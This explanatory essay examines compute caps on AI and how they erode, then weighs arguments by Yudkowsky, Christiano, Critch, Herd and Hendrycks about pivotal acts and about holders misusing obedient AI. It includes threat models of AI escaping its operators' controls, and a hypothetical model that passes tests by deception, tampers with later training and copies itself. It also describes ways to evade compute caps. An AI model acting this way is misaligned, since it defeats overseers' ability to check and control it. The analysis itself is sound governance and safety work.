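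Estimates of the annual improvement vary widely. The three families gave central estimates of about 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range runs from 1x, meaning no improvement, to 50x. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, where several of them work, gives a best guess of 10x and an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Over three years, 4x a year compounds to 64x, and 20x a year compounds to 8,000x.

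| Efficiency gain per year | Starting computation that a fixed cap matches after three years | Cap that would hold ability steady, starting from 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 times the cap | 10²⁷ |
| 3x | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6x | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10x | 1,000 times | 10²⁴ |
| 50x | 125,000 times | 8 × 10²¹ |

Ho and colleagues also estimate that AI models' ability would rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale if training computation stayed fixed. Over three years, that would add 0.9 units, about the difference between OpenAI's models GPT-4o and GPT-5. The estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the three-year gain could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5 units.

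A cap on training computation can slow AI development even if efficiency gains weaken it over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about 5x a year. If that growth continued and efficiency also improved 6x a year, after three years developers would have the equivalent of 27,000 times the computation they started with. If a cap held computation at its starting level, they would have the equivalent of 216 times.

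The historical rate of algorithmic progress may also overstate how fast a worldwide cap would erode. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match a level of ability others have already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Distillation helps developers catch up in this way, but Epoch AI points out that it does not let them surpass the larger models they copy from. Under a worldwide cap, nobody would have a model above the cap to copy.

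Efficiency gains may depend on training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the main improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Others estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over a decade, but the gain might be only 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. If so, a cap that stopped runs from growing would also slow the efficiency gains that make the cap less effective over time. But Epoch AI notes that the experiments were small and that the result for large models relies on extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. It adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thinks that better data probably explains this.

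A cap could also slow research if researchers need large computers to find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the biggest advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. But Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two prominent open models and found that about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, so they may understate the computation researchers used. He expects the typical innovation to take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 if the trend continues. That is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, so the cap would do little to slow this research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI systems that automate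 the research could weaken a cap faster.

### Longer reasoning and many copies

Developers can make a finished model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer before it answers, or by having it generate many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as a way around limits on training computation, because the extra ability comes from computation used after training. Fine-tuning is another way around these limits, since it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

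Aguirre's caps cover both, because they limit running speed and count all the computation behind an output. They still allow a lot of computation. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train could reason at the maximum speed for about 104 days before a single output reached his limit of 10²⁷. *Beyond Training* adds that limits on running computation erode in the same way as limits on training, because as algorithms improve, a model needs less computation to give an equally good answer.

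Many copies of a model working together can also do things that one copy could not. Barnett says that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If each copy ran on eight chips, the 10,000 chips that trained a model could afterwards run 1,250 copies. These copies could divide a large project among themselves. Bostrom describes this as another route to superintelligence, and a speed limit on each copy does not block it.

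Aguirre applies his speed limit to whole systems of connected models, so copies that worked together would share one allowance. But his count of past computation stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so a company might restart the count at every step by having staff rewrite each copy's work before passing it to the next. Waiting for the staff would slow the copies down, but it would not stop a large and patient organisation.

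As prices fall, the same budget can run more copies of a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by 5x to 10x a year. At that rate, the same budget would pay for 125 to 1,000 times as much work of that quality after three years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition, which don't reduce the number of operations needed, so a cap on operations would weaken more slowly than prices fall. Price is the relevant measure for anyone who escapes the cap, such as a thief with a stolen model and a few unregistered chips.

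### Lowering the caps

Aguirre addresses the erosion problem by making his caps adjustable, so that an international agency could lower them to compensate for better algorithms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its computation thresholds without the full approval of Parliament.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with a much lower starting cap. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. The ban would cover a training run the size of the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though people could go on using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than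 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, which weaken the caps by reducing the computation needed to train a powerful model.

These measures would make a computation limit much stronger, but regulators would still have to know how fast to lower it. Suppose that each year they lowered the cap by a factor of 6 while efficiency improved by a factor of 50. After three years, the cap would allow the equivalent of almost 600 times as much computation as they intended. If they lowered it too fast, they would forbid useful systems that pose no danger, perhaps including some that could protect people. Barnett argues that nobody can currently predict at what point a model becomes dangerous enough to matter, so he advises acting early.

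Lowering the cap on training also does nothing about models that developers have already trained. Barnett says that verifying the deletion of a model's weights is an unsolved problem, because training spreads copies across many chips and anyone with access can make more. Regulators would have to restrict running such a model even on small clusters. He thinks governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible if algorithms eventually made it possible to train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

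### Who can lift a cap

Whoever can lower a cap can usually raise it. A company that owns an AI system and also acts as the governor of its own chips can issue itself a larger licence whenever it wants. The limit then binds only the company's users and, if the AI cannot get the governor's keys, the AI itself.

In Aguirre's default arrangement, the governor is the firm that sells the chips. The governor is therefore separate from most AI developers, but not from a developer that designs its own chips or from a government that can give the seller orders. His plan begins with a pause requested by the US executive branch, which could lift it if other countries refused to take similar steps. Later, an international agency would agree the limits with signatory countries, and could raise them if it judged this safe.

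He also suggests dividing the governor's power, so that a chip needs signed permission from, say, three of five governors. A holder that controls two governors could not lift the cap alone, but one that gains influence over a third could. Any three governors could also halt everyone's work by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures would make the cap hardest to lift, but would let any one governor shut the system down.

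Scher and colleagues would give the decision to an executive council that begins with the United States and China and stays small so that it can change the rules quickly. If both had to consent, neither could raise the caps alone. But the caps themselves would not stop the two from agreeing to raise them for their own projects, and countries outside the council would have no vote.

Signatures also limit chips only while the chips enforce the signature requirement. A holder keeps the chips in its own buildings and has plenty of time to tamper with them. Barnett notes that a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to extract a model's weights from secure hardware. A state might even manufacture chips without a governor. To constrain such a holder, other parties need inspectors inside its data centres, control over its supply of new chips, and a way to make it comply when the inspectors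 find a violation.

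## The case that no weak AI could prevent a later catastrophe

Yudkowsky argues that a limited AI would always be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, in which case even a limit that nobody can lift is not enough. He made the argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the pseudonymous reviewer lc still considers the list the most authoritative explanation of Yudkowsky's views.

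Yudkowsky claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts". A pivotal weak act is something that would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and that an AI could do while passively safe, meaning too weak to do great harm whatever it aims at. In terms of the two thresholds, Yudkowsky holds that P, the ability needed for protection, is above D, the ability sufficient for catastrophe.

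An act can be gentle and uncontroversial without being "weak" in the sense used here. *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether nanobots (microscopic robots) that eat only dangerous AGIs would qualify. One reply explains that an act is not weak if it would fail catastrophically with a misaligned AI. An AI with the wrong aims could design nanobots that eat other things, so this act would not qualify.

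Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that completes a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so his pessimism does not come from a demand for perfect safety.

### Why protection might require a dangerous AI

Yudkowsky argues that the time to prevent a catastrophe is limited. He expects that two years after one developer can destroy the world, about five others will be able to as well. AI chips are widespread and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker organisations become able to build AGI. If the leading developers all hold back, they gain time, but others still catch up unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. Yudkowsky says a safe but weak AI would not stop them.

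He also thinks that people cannot stop the other developers without AI's help. They would face organisations that are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. If anyone knew of an act that would work, people could do it now, without waiting for AI.

The AI would therefore have to work out something that people could not, so they could not fully check its plan either. Yudkowsky thinks that if people can completely understand an AI's plan in advance, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. They could not be that sure of understanding a plan from someone equally intelligent who was trying to fool them.

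Finally, he argues that thinking at this level is never passively safe, because the methods that solve hard problems also solve related problems that nobody wanted solved. He compares this to a system that drives red cars, which will inevitably be able to drive blue ones. Developers also cannot let an AI practise a pivotal act. They can easily run millions of harmless exercises, but he doubts that these would teach it to build nanotechnology, and they could not let it fail a thousand times at something the whole world would notice. The AI's abilities would therefore have to extend far beyond its training, and its good behaviour would have to extend just as far, on the first try.

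If people can do a proposed protective task themselves, they don't need the AI, and if they can't, an AI that can do it is too capable for weakness to keep it safe.

### Destroying every advanced chip

Yudkowsky's usual example of an AI powerful enough to prevent a later catastrophe is one that destroys all the world's GPUs, the processors used to train most large models. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he described self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt only GPUs.

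He does not recommend this plan. The nanomachines would have to find their targets in a very complicated environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to do safely. He chose it as an example because every act he considers strong enough is politically unacceptable, and he did not want to argue about a plan he might actually favour. If anyone is outraged by this one, he can tell them he does not intend to carry it out. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power required. If it were not an overestimate, he says, it would itself be the least powerful act that works.

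The example shows the scale of the problem, but it is weak evidence about P. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had in mind a different act that would be easier to do safely, but he did not say what it was. Readers therefore cannot judge whether that act would still require a superhuman engineer or could be done with much less ability.

Yudkowsky's secrecy also weakens his evidence that no pivotal weak act exists. He argues that people have searched for one and found none, and that there is no reason to expect one. One reader of AGI Ruin objected that it is hard to prove that something does not exist. The failed search is some evidence, but only a small community took part, and its members may keep politically toxic ideas to themselves, as he does.

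### Bensinger's version

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, set out the wider case as explicit premises after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for an argument in that form. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is about "STEM-level AGI", which can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. Bensinger holds that, by default, such systems will not value human survival for its own sake, that systems without this value will want to kill everyone if they can, and that developers will soon make them capable enough to succeed. He thinks only a breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination would prevent this, and that very likely neither will come in time. He expects humanity to destroy itself within five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI, and possibly within three months.

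In breaking down these premises, Bensinger argues that STEM-level AGIs will pursue goals, and that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather power and remove people who might interfere. If so, the least careful developers will build something lethal. A careful developer would then want to perform a pivotal act, using its own AGI to stop them. Bensinger therefore also needs a much stronger claim, that even the most careful developers will probably fail to remove these dangerous incentives from an AGI strong enough for such an act. He adds that they will probably also fail to make it want to carry out the act they intend.

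Bensinger argues that the promising acts require new science. Scientists have to keep their thinking on the few questions that matter, and it will be hard to keep an AI that is this strategic about its own thoughts from being strategic about the outside world. He uses "goals" to mean only that a system steers events towards some outcomes. An AI that produces only text can do that through people who carry out its instructions.

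This version also allows for an alternative to a pivotal act, which is easy to miss in Yudkowsky's. Bensinger says that humanity needs a pivotal act "or some other way" of pausing AGI development for as long as researchers need. So even if no weak AI can perform a pivotal act, people might still be able to arrange a pause.

### Whether skill in one field brings skill in the rest

In the 2021 discussion, Ngo suggested using AI to advance alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo replied that solving intellectual problems seemed safer than pursuing outcomes in the world. He argued that an AI trained mainly to make predictions might understand the world better than people do but be much less inclined to pursue goals. Similarly, an AI trained to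 prove theorems might become far better than any mathematician without having any goals outside mathematics.

Yudkowsky did not rule this out. He said that if proving theorems could save the world, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He imagined aliens who promise humanity an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a difficult problem in number theory. A system that had memorised a vast number of fairly shallow proof patterns might find such a proof. But he saw no significant overlap between finding it and solving alignment.

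He thought that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily they can be separated. Humans have a brain region for vision but none for designing cars, which they do with faculties that evolved for other purposes. He expected the same of AI, with skill at proving theorems carrying over to making tools and manipulating people more than Ngo supposed.

Ngo drew a different lesson from evolution. He argued that it shaped people to survive and compete for power, and hardly at all to do science. He therefore expected an AI trained for science to reach Einstein's level in science well before it reached a comparable level at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed but thought Ngo would overestimate how far he could push the AI's scientific ability before it also became able to take over. He thought an AGI at the very low end of human intelligence, trained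 only on subjects such as mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

Their disagreement is thus largely about which ability comes first, and by how much. A participant in a later forum thread framed the question around the first AI able to perform a given pivotal task. A highly intelligent AI with strong goals may be dangerous whatever task it is given, but it doesn't follow that the first AI able to do the task would have such goals. The participant hoped that this first AI would be comparatively bad at taking over the world, but accepted that a sufficiently general AI could do so even if this was not its main strength.

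Later experience partly supports both sides. lc argues that the red-car claim has proved wrong in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training exercises for particular kinds of work, and a model improves much faster at the work it practises than at everything else. lc reasons that if practice at mathematics improved everything, the companies would have little need for separate exercises in software and law. Habryka objected in the comments that each new generation of models has improved across many fields at once, and that specialised training can push a model only a little beyond the general frontier. He agreed that an AI can be excellent at chess and useless elsewhere, but his concern was with an AI good enough at alignment research to matter.

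Another commenter sided with lc because this kind of training had generalised less than expected. None of them had measurements of how much practice in one field improves others. The uneven progress is still a real problem for the red-car comparison, because red and blue cars differ only in paint, which has nothing to do with driving, whereas research and conquest differ in more than that. How much more they differ at the level of capability a protective task requires is unknown, and Habryka's point about the frontier suggests that developers cannot make the gap as wide as they like.

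### Rival laboratories and the AI's own operators

A commenter on AGI Ruin offered a separate argument that does not depend on any theory of intelligence. A pivotal act must disrupt other laboratories' plans, which those laboratories will defend. The laboratory that owns the pivotal AI also has a plan to defend, and an AI that can overcome everyone else's defences can presumably overcome its owner's. Doing so would at least give the AI full control of the computers it runs on, though it would not directly end the world.

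The argument is strong when the protective task is to defeat people who resist. An AI that can break into any rival's data centre could probably break the controls in its own, and one that can persuade every other laboratory's leaders to stop could probably persuade its operators to let it out. The operators have some advantages over rivals, since they can study the AI, restrict what it knows about their controls and switch it off. But the AI is already inside their defences, and they have to rely on its work.

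The commenter's argument is much weaker against a task that doesn't require defeating anyone. For example, an AI might help inspectors verify that nobody is training a large model without being able to get past its operators' controls. Yudkowsky would answer that no task of this kind would be enough, so the commenter's argument cannot replace Yudkowsky's claim that people are unable to stop the race themselves.

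### Whether people can stop the race themselves

Yudkowsky's critics have made the most progress on this point. lc notes that training a leading model has become far more demanding since 2022, and that making and running AI takes the close cooperation of many hundreds of thousands of people. Governments that were serious about preventing dangerous AI could therefore do so for more than two years, even as algorithms improved. In support, lc cites a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had always allowed for delay, and had denied only that it could last without a worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software. That is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's original list.

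Other readers of the list suggested first talking to the few people who run the leading companies. Those who replied doubted this would work. They said that companies and governments compete for the large benefits of AI, and that cheating on an agreement is tempting and hard to detect. An agreement might also cover too little, they said, because nobody knows exactly which research is dangerous.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano accepts that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem and that countries have often failed at easier ones. But he thinks ordinary politics is much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive. He thinks someone would need extreme confidence about the details of politics to prefer a route that Yudkowsky himself believes carries an overwhelming risk of destroying the world.

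If people cannot stop AI development, only a more capable mind will help. But if they could stop it and will not, they lack agreement, and a fairly modest AI might help them reach it by helping to produce convincing evidence of the danger or to design inspections that countries would trust. Yudkowsky dismisses one idea of this kind, releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to make scientifically sound arguments, because it would not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He seems right about Twitter, but his objection does little to show that every way of helping governments to act would fail.

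### Work that people understand but cannot finish

Yudkowsky's dilemma covers tasks that people can do and tasks that are beyond them, but it leaves out tasks that they understand but don't have the time or staff to complete. Suppose that protecting the world required careful work on a million items, each of which takes a specialist one week. That would take one person about 20,000 years, or a thousand specialists twenty years, far too slow for a two-year deadline. A hundred thousand copies of an AI, each no better than a specialist, could finish in ten weeks. In computer security, lc reports something similar on a small scale, with AI models doing far more work than lc could but almost none that lc would not understand.

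This gap in the dilemma does not by itself show that limited AI is safe. A hundred thousand specialist copies could do enormous damage if they shared a bad aim, even though no single copy could. Whether such a group is passively safe depends on how well its operators can keep the copies apart and check their work.

Christiano directly disagrees with Yudkowsky about checking. He says that in almost every field of research and development, it is much easier to verify a good solution than to come up with one. If so, people could use an AI's design or proof even if they couldn't have produced it themselves. A formal proof is the clearest case, because a simple program can check every step, no matter how the proof was produced.

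A commenter on lc's review was less hopeful that people could check a design in time. They could in principle understand a plan for chip-destroying nanomachines, but it might take them months or years to be sure that the machines would attack only chips, and not people or the AI's own off-switch. That would be too long if rivals were a few months behind. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* makes a related objection, that formal proof is a poor model for most reasoning because a reader who sees only a small piece of a complicated informal argument may be unable to judge it. A product that people can check would get around Yudkowsky's argument, but nobody has yet named a theorem that would protect the world.

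### Many modest contributions

Christiano also denies that safety has to come from a single act. Aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly and use up what he calls "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Together these could greatly reduce the risk, although none is pivotal. He expects AI to contribute to alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also expects that the first systems to carry out impressive projects will probably have trained on small tasks with quick feedback, then combined these skills in large collaborations that at first include many people. lc thinks this prediction describes the AI models of 2026 well.

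He also doubts that an AI able to do pivotal research would necessarily be a master manipulator, because its developers would train it mainly for research, give it research tools and have many copies work together. He weakly expects AI to have a greater advantage over people in research than in manipulation, since evolution prepared people to deal with one another but hardly prepared them for research.

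Several others prefer to avoid the word "act". Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, accepts Yudkowsky's claim about weak acts but proposes a process spread over many institutions. The reviewer of Christiano's reply prefers the term "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defense takes. A forum critic compared AI safety with the safety of a nuclear power station, where heroic firefighters might save the plant in an emergency but most of the safety comes from many layers of engineered protection.

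Modest measures can make an AI catastrophe much less likely over a few years and still leave it likely over decades. Suppose the risk is 20% a year. The chance of getting through five years is then about 33%. If several measures together halve the annual risk to 10%, that chance rises to 59%, a large gain without any pivotal act. But at 10% a year, the chance of getting through twenty years is only 12%, so the risk has to keep falling or something has to end it. Another forum participant similarly argued that many plans sound helpful, but that even all of them together may not end what some call the acute risk period, the time during which anyone might build a catastrophic AI.

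Modest AI help may also speed up AI research more than alignment research. Christiano argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can greatly accelerate alignment research too. The reviewer of his reply doubts this, because it may be much easier to define success precisely and train systems to achieve it in AI research than in alignment research. In that case, D-level systems would arrive sooner, but the means of controlling them would lag behind.

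Gradual progress in ability does not guarantee that danger will grow gradually either. In another comment on lc's review, a reader imagined a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last. Several in a row appear safe, and the tests seem to work. The next one is just capable enough to pass the tests by deception, tamper with the training of later models and copy itself elsewhere. The step up in ability is no larger than the others, but the danger goes from almost nothing to catastrophic. Even if such a threshold exists, Christiano may be right that a great deal of useful work happens below it, but he has not shown that this work will be enough.

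### From a pivotal act to an international halt

MIRI's recent publications call for a halt that does not require a pivotal act by an AI developer. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would rely on governments, inspectors and restrictions on chips and research. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, from May 2026, justifies it on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues say they believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries implemented it today. They warn that advances in AI could make it less effective and acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

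That political will may be growing. In autumn 2026 MIRI wrote that a global conversation on AI had begun, citing a series of rogue AI incidents and calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees. These calls are still far from a treaty that restricts everyone.

Yudkowsky has not changed his mind about weak AI. In a comment on the *Critical review*, he wrote that researchers cannot solve the problem by adjusting passively safe systems and hoping their behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He does not expect clever theory to solve it either. His advice is to "back off and augment", meaning to stop and make people more intelligent before trying again. The part of his argument about human action has changed. In 2021 he told Ngo that apparently no act people could carry out unaided would prevent the destruction of the world, but an enforceable treaty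 would be such an act.

A halt enforced by governments would also make a limited AI's task much easier. The AI might only have to help inspectors look for violations, which requires far less ability than stopping developers who are racing ahead. The halt would have to last, though, and Scher and colleagues plan for a long one because nobody knows how much time alignment research will need.

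## The case that protective power can be misused by its holder

Suppose a developer overcomes these difficulties and builds an AI that can stop every later unsafe AI and does exactly what its holder tells it. Nobody then has to fear the AI's own aims, but its holder can order it to do other things. Arbital admits that a task-directed AI, or genie, has "ongoing moral hazard as it is used". With a sovereign, which takes no orders, people are tempted mainly while they are building it, when they may not yet have much power over anyone else. A genie's holder is tempted when a powerful AI is already there to carry out the order.

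Limits on an AI's goals and effort don't remove the risk that its holder will misuse it, because they restrict how the AI does a task, not which task it receives. An AI that would paint one car and stop would also, if told to, shut down one city's power supply and stop.

### Power that reaches beyond AI projects

The temptation matters more because the AI's power could also be used against targets other than dangerous AI projects. To stop every rival by force, the holder has to find them all, even the hidden ones, and overcome their defences, including those of states with armies. The holder then has to keep watch, because people can rebuild. A system that can find a concealed data centre can also find an opposition party's servers, and one that can disable a rival laboratory can probably disable a bank.

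A more selective weapon, such as nanomachines that melt only GPUs, would do no direct harm to anything else. But its holder could still threaten a government's chips to make it obey, and an AI that can design these nanomachines can presumably design others.

One commenter on Andrew Critch's post *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) expected every government on Earth to respond to such an attack by treating the AI's developers as enemies and starting to rebuild its chip factories. To prevent that, the commenter argued, the developers would need an AI that could defeat every army, and would then have to become the world's government or control the existing ones. Another commenter suggested gentler methods, such as AI-written propaganda or nanomachines that are very hard to eradicate. The first replied that propaganda on that scale was also a way of taking over governments, and that people would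 find ways around the nanomachines' definition of a GPU.

If protection means overpowering every developer that refuses to stop, including those backed by armed states, an AI with ability P can overpower those states, and its holder could use the same ability to rule them. A permanent world dictatorship is surely a catastrophe, so D, the ability sufficient for catastrophe in anyone's hands, would be no higher than P. No AI could then be both sufficient for protection and safe. This argument applies only to protection by force. An AI that repairs software with its owners' consent, or helps inspectors whom governments have admitted, doesn't have to defeat anyone.

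People who defend pivotal acts reply that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but that none exists, so the job falls to whoever can do it. That may explain why a developer would act alone, but it gives other people no reason to trust the developer afterwards.

### What planning a pivotal act does

Critch argues that a plan to shut down all other AGI projects does harm long before anyone can carry it out. His examples include hacking into competitors' systems, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, closing them down through AI-generated media campaigns, and threatening them until they stop.

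An organisation with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Critch expects these people to be bad at cooperating in good faith with other institutions. As the team grows and its members know one another less well, they may also start to suspect that colleagues with more ordinary opinions are disloyal. If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

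Competitors will learn of the plan, partly from staff who change jobs. They will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race harder and take more risks to finish first. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the company's chief executive should be nervous too, because developers who are willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with a copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

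Critch has heard the usual justification for these plans from dozens of people. They argue that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he would say "the world" lets the projects continue, not "the group". He denies that the conclusion follows, because it assumes the group must do everything itself. He thinks a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and the outsiders can help bring in regulation.

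He thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible state builds one unsafely. One possibility is a non-nuclear device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he objects to AGI developers planning and building such weapons themselves. Keeping the weapons away from whoever has the strongest AI would divide the power, although their holders would still face a moral hazard.

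The main reply came from a commenter whom Critch addresses as John. He pointed out that the world still has not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, sometimes making them more dangerous, despite plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulating it. John expected AI to be harder to regulate, because its most important problems are difficult to notice and it involves much more money. He also said that Critch should have compared a pivotal act by one group with one that the major governments carry out together. He thought that aiming to act alone makes success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others react. Critch answered that John was still judging the act by itself and ignoring the fear and panic that such a project would cause beforehand.

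John is right that the two routes need comparing, but he offered no calculation to support his estimate. He also compared them only by their effect on extinction risk, which leaves out what the holder does with its power after succeeding. Later events modestly supported Critch. About a year after the post, one of its critics conceded losing "at least some Bayes points", meaning that events had counted somewhat against the criticism. Governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, although there was still no ban and the critic did not expect one.

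Another commenter took a middle position, arguing that nobody should found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but that a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of one should use it. The commenter accepted that such a person might act before being sure the AI was safe, but thought this danger could be handled by weighing risks and benefits in the ordinary way, and asked whether there was any reason to expect a systematic bias. Moral hazard is one such reason, because the people who saved the world this way would also become the most powerful people in the world.

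### Dividing the work among many institutions

Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet much more secure and use a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own territories. Critch thinks the process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and more practical because nobody would have to staff a laboratory with people prepared to attack other companies. He does not claim that humanity will manage the coordination it requires.

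Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening, and that a vague plan only sounds less frightening.

His questions expose a gap in Critch's example. Even if the construction is divided up, one body still holds the power if it can order all the emitters to fire. The operators of a network that can shut down any equipment that looks like a rogue AI can use it against other equipment by changing the definition of "rogue". One reader asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. Another expected any system that could recognise rogue AIs to be too complex to secure against hackers, so someone might also steal control of the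 network. A better version would give each country control of the emitters on its territory. No single holder could then use the whole network, but any country could protect an unsafe project by leaving its emitters off.

### Many holders of obedient AIs

If nobody forces the other projects to stop, obedient AIs may spread to many holders. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* explores this possibility. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because this seems easier than giving an AI good values of its own, and partly because the people who run AGI projects like power.

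Herd also expects progress to be fairly gradual, so the first AGI will not be able to melt the world's GPUs. Its holder would have to sabotage other projects by hacking their software, then monitor the world for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the holder might not dare to try. More and more people would then control AGIs that can repeatedly improve themselves. Any of them could order an AGI to hide, build robot factories, become more intelligent and attack once it was sure to win.

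Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by attacking but all would be better off if nobody did. The parties would play only once, so they could not build trust or punish an attacker later. The first to attack would probably win. Decent holders would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so Herd fears that the worst holders would attack first and control the future.

Suppose each holder has an independent 1% chance per year of ordering such an attack. The chance of an attack within ten years is just under 10% with one holder, about 40% with five, and more than 99% with fifty. An attack is less likely with a single holder, but nobody would be able to resist it.

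A commenter found a conflict in Herd's argument. If the first attacker wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because a successful first attack is one. If a pivotal act is too difficult, the winner of a first attack cannot stop others from building new AIs and displacing it. Herd accepted that the same abilities serve both purposes. But he said that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody, and that the person who carries it out may be the worst of the holders rather than the best.

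Two days after publishing the post, Herd added that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGIs spread, even if it was risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely. They would then use their obedient AIs to work out how to give an AI good values, and release a sovereign. This would end the ongoing moral hazard because nobody would be giving orders any more, but until then everything would depend on the holders' good behaviour.

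He thinks humanity might survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, as it has so far survived nine states having nuclear weapons. He doubts this could last indefinitely unless the AIs find better ways to cooperate than people have.

### Why rival states would sabotage the project

Governments may not wait to find out whether the AI's holder can be trusted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a state whose rival is building a very powerful AI is in danger whether or not the rival keeps control of it. A rival that loses control of the AI endangers everyone, while one that keeps control can dictate terms to everyone else. Making the AI perfectly obedient removes only the first danger and may increase the second.

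Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to sabotage one another's most threatening projects, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state could begin by spying on a project, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre itself. Building underground would protect against some of these attacks, but the project would still be exposed to spies and hackers. It could also make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

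"Superintelligence Strategy" applies this reasoning to a proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the United States build superintelligence in a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project. The paper argues that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not wait for the result. Rivals would respond the same way to a project meant for protection, because they could not see its builders' intentions. Limits on the AI would not reassure them either if the holder could remove those limits later.

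The threat of sabotage might restrain a holder when no law can. But it works only if rivals discover the project in time, and better algorithms may one day let a developer do in a small, hidden facility what now takes a conspicuous data centre. A state that misjudges its rival might also start a war over a harmless project. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that check whether a project stays within its declared limits without revealing its secrets. They call inspection by AI speculative but increasingly plausible.

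### Seizing power at home

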